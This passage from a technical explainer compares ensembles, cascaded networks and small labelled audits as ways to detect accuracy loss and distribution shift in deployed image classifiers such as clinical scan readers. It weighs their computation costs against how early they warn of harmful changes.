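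Among the smallest networks, by contrast, ensembles of EfficientNet-B0 were much less accurate than B1 for the same computation. Kondratyuk and colleagues suggest that ensembling helps more when networks are large enough to overfit. They also left out the specialised image alterations that normally limit overfitting in EfficientNets, which may have favoured the ensembles. Searching for a different architecture for each member worked no better than using the best architecture for all of them.

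These results concern ensembles that make every prediction, and they measure only accuracy on photographs like those in the training data. Xia and Bouganis extended the comparison to uncertainty and found that larger EfficientNets weren't always better than smaller ones at detecting pictures of plants as out-of-distribution, while ensembles of two networks reliably did better than either member alone. This makes an ensemble the safer choice for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, although Abe and colleagues found that a suitable larger network can match an ensemble's uncertainty.

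If a monitor checks 1% of inputs, the extra 4% of inference computation it needs would allow almost no increase in the size of the deployed network, so comparing it with a larger network isn't useful. Moving from EfficientNet-B3 to B5 multiplies the operations per image by almost six and raises ImageNet accuracy from 81.3% to 83.3%. A larger network also doesn't warn anyone when its answers get worse, even though it improves them overall.

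### A small labelled audit

A random sample of labelled inputs measures accuracy directly. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, with the same 5% false-alarm rate and 90% detection rate, takes about 221 labels, or a little over seven hours if a specialist needs two minutes per image. Detecting a fall to 93% takes about 1,175 labels, or 39 hours.

The audit has to use a random sample of scans. If the clinic labels only the scans its networks disagree on, it will overestimate the error rate and miss mistakes that all the networks make confidently. It can still send the scans they disagree on to a specialist for the patients' sake, as long as it keeps them out of the accuracy estimate or weights them correctly.

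An audit also catches changes that no score computed without labels can reveal, such as a new definition of cancer. It works less well in breast screening, where agreement with a specialist has to substitute for accuracy until the missed cancers are found. But where reliable labels take a day to get, an audit of 221 inputs every few months is hard for an ensemble to beat, because it needs no additional networks and a low result is direct evidence of harm.

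### Calling extra networks only when needed

Cascades reduce the computation an ensemble needs to serve predictions. The first network classifies every input. If its highest class probability is below a threshold, a second network classifies the input, and the cascade averages their predictions. The cascade keeps adding networks until the highest averaged probability is high enough or no networks remain.

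In *Wisdom of Committees*, Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020) built a cascade from one EfficientNet-B3 and three B5 networks. It matched the accuracy of the much larger B7 with 5.4 times fewer operations on average, because 67.3% of the images needed only the first network and 5.5% needed all four. On Google's AI chips, the delay for a single image fell from 126.6 to 23.2 milliseconds. When the chips processed images in batches, throughput rose 3.5-fold, less than the 5.4-fold reduction in operations.

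Such averages depend on how many inputs are easy, which a shift can change. Another of their cascades matched EfficientNet-B6 with an average of 4.1 billion operations per image instead of 19.1 billion, but an image that went through every network took 25.9 billion. If a new scanner made the first network uncertain about every image, computation could rise sixfold when the clinic most needed the predictions. Wang and colleagues found a different cascade with the same accuracy that never took more than 15.0 billion operations, and its average was almost as low. That cascade would be better for an operator with a fixed number of processors.

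Xia and Bouganis adapted cascades to uncertainty estimation. Suppose a clinic accepts confident predictions and sends uncertain ones to a doctor. A second network helps most with scans near the boundary between the two groups, so their method runs it only on those, which make up 20% of familiar images. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. "Accepted" is the share of predictions the system can keep while holding the error rate among them at 5%.

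| System | Accepted | Images per second | Delay for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 826 | 39.7 ms |
| Two networks | 57.5% | 439 | 84.2 ms |
| Cascade of two | 57.0% | 687 | 50.6 ms |

The cascade kept most of the benefit with 20% more computation. When the inputs included OOD images, more than 20% of them could fall near the boundary, which slowed the cascade. Xia and Bouganis restored its speed by recalculating the boundary region from unlabelled inputs received during deployment. However, this fix has a drawback for monitoring because it removes a visible sign that the inputs have changed.

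The share of inputs that reach the second network can serve as an alarm without extra computation. If that share is normally 33% and a shift raises it to 40%, the formula above gives about 387 independent inputs for reliable detection. But the alarm still relies on the first network's confidence. If that network is wrong with high confidence, the cascade never runs another network that might give a different answer.

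*Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) partly avoids that problem. Several small models classify every input, and the system calls larger ones only when the small ones disagree. An operator who already uses such a system gets a disagreement rate for all traffic and has no reason to run a separate monitoring ensemble. The small models can still make the same mistake, in which case the input never reaches the larger ones.

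### Evidence from use

*MedBayes-Lite* (2025) warns that ensembles and SWAG can be hard to deploy at scale where clinics have strict limits on delay or memory. It proposes a lighter alternative, which could bias the comparison. This concern applies mainly to systems that must finish before a doctor sees the result. A monitor that processes a sample overnight avoids the limit on delay, and it can load one ensemble member at a time if memory is short.

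Nguyen and colleagues say their monitor, D3M, suits hospitals and small devices because it needs only one pass through the backbone per input and no stored training data. An operator who changes the batch size has to recalibrate, because the reference rates hold only for the size used to compute them.

The tests on hospital records replay past admissions, so they can show how often an alarm would have sounded, but not whether staff would have acted on it or patients would have done better. In the London screening trial, Kelly and colleagues acted on a warning from live traffic and measured the effect. But that warning came from a comparison with human readers, so the result supports monitoring in general, not ensembles in particular.

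To measure what an ensemble adds, a clinic could run the ensemble's alarm silently alongside one based on the deployed network's own score, with both set to the same false-alarm rate. Once labels arrive, the clinic can count how many harmful changes each alarm caught and how many days earlier the ensemble's alarm went off. Harmful changes are rare, so one clinic might wait years for a clear answer. Several clinics with the same classifier would learn faster by pooling their records.

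### When a monitoring ensemble is worth buying

Developers often train a classifier several times while choosing its settings, and they can keep the best runs as ensemble members. The clinic then avoids most of the extra training, and 4% more inference is easy to justify if the ensemble gives any additional warning.

If the clinic has to pay for new training runs, it should first test the ensemble on past changes whose effect on accuracy it knows, such as an earlier scanner replacement. Suppose this test suggests that the ensemble would raise an alarm a week before the free one from the deployed network. With 1,000 scans a week and five extra errors per 100 scans, the earlier warning would prevent 50 errors each time. If such a change happens every two years, the ensemble would prevent an average of 25 errors a year but require four extra training runs with every update. The extra training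 could be worthwhile if the errors are missed cancers, but not if they are mislabelled holiday photographs.

Paying for an ensemble makes most sense when reliable labels take months, errors are expensive, the classifier rarely changes, and somebody has the authority to act on an alarm. The money is better spent on labels if a specialist can label a few hundred random inputs within days, or if the deployed network's own score catches the same past failures just as early. The same is true if a clinic's main worry is that the correct answers will change, or if the proposed ensemble members are lightly fine-tuned copies of one model that almost never disagree.
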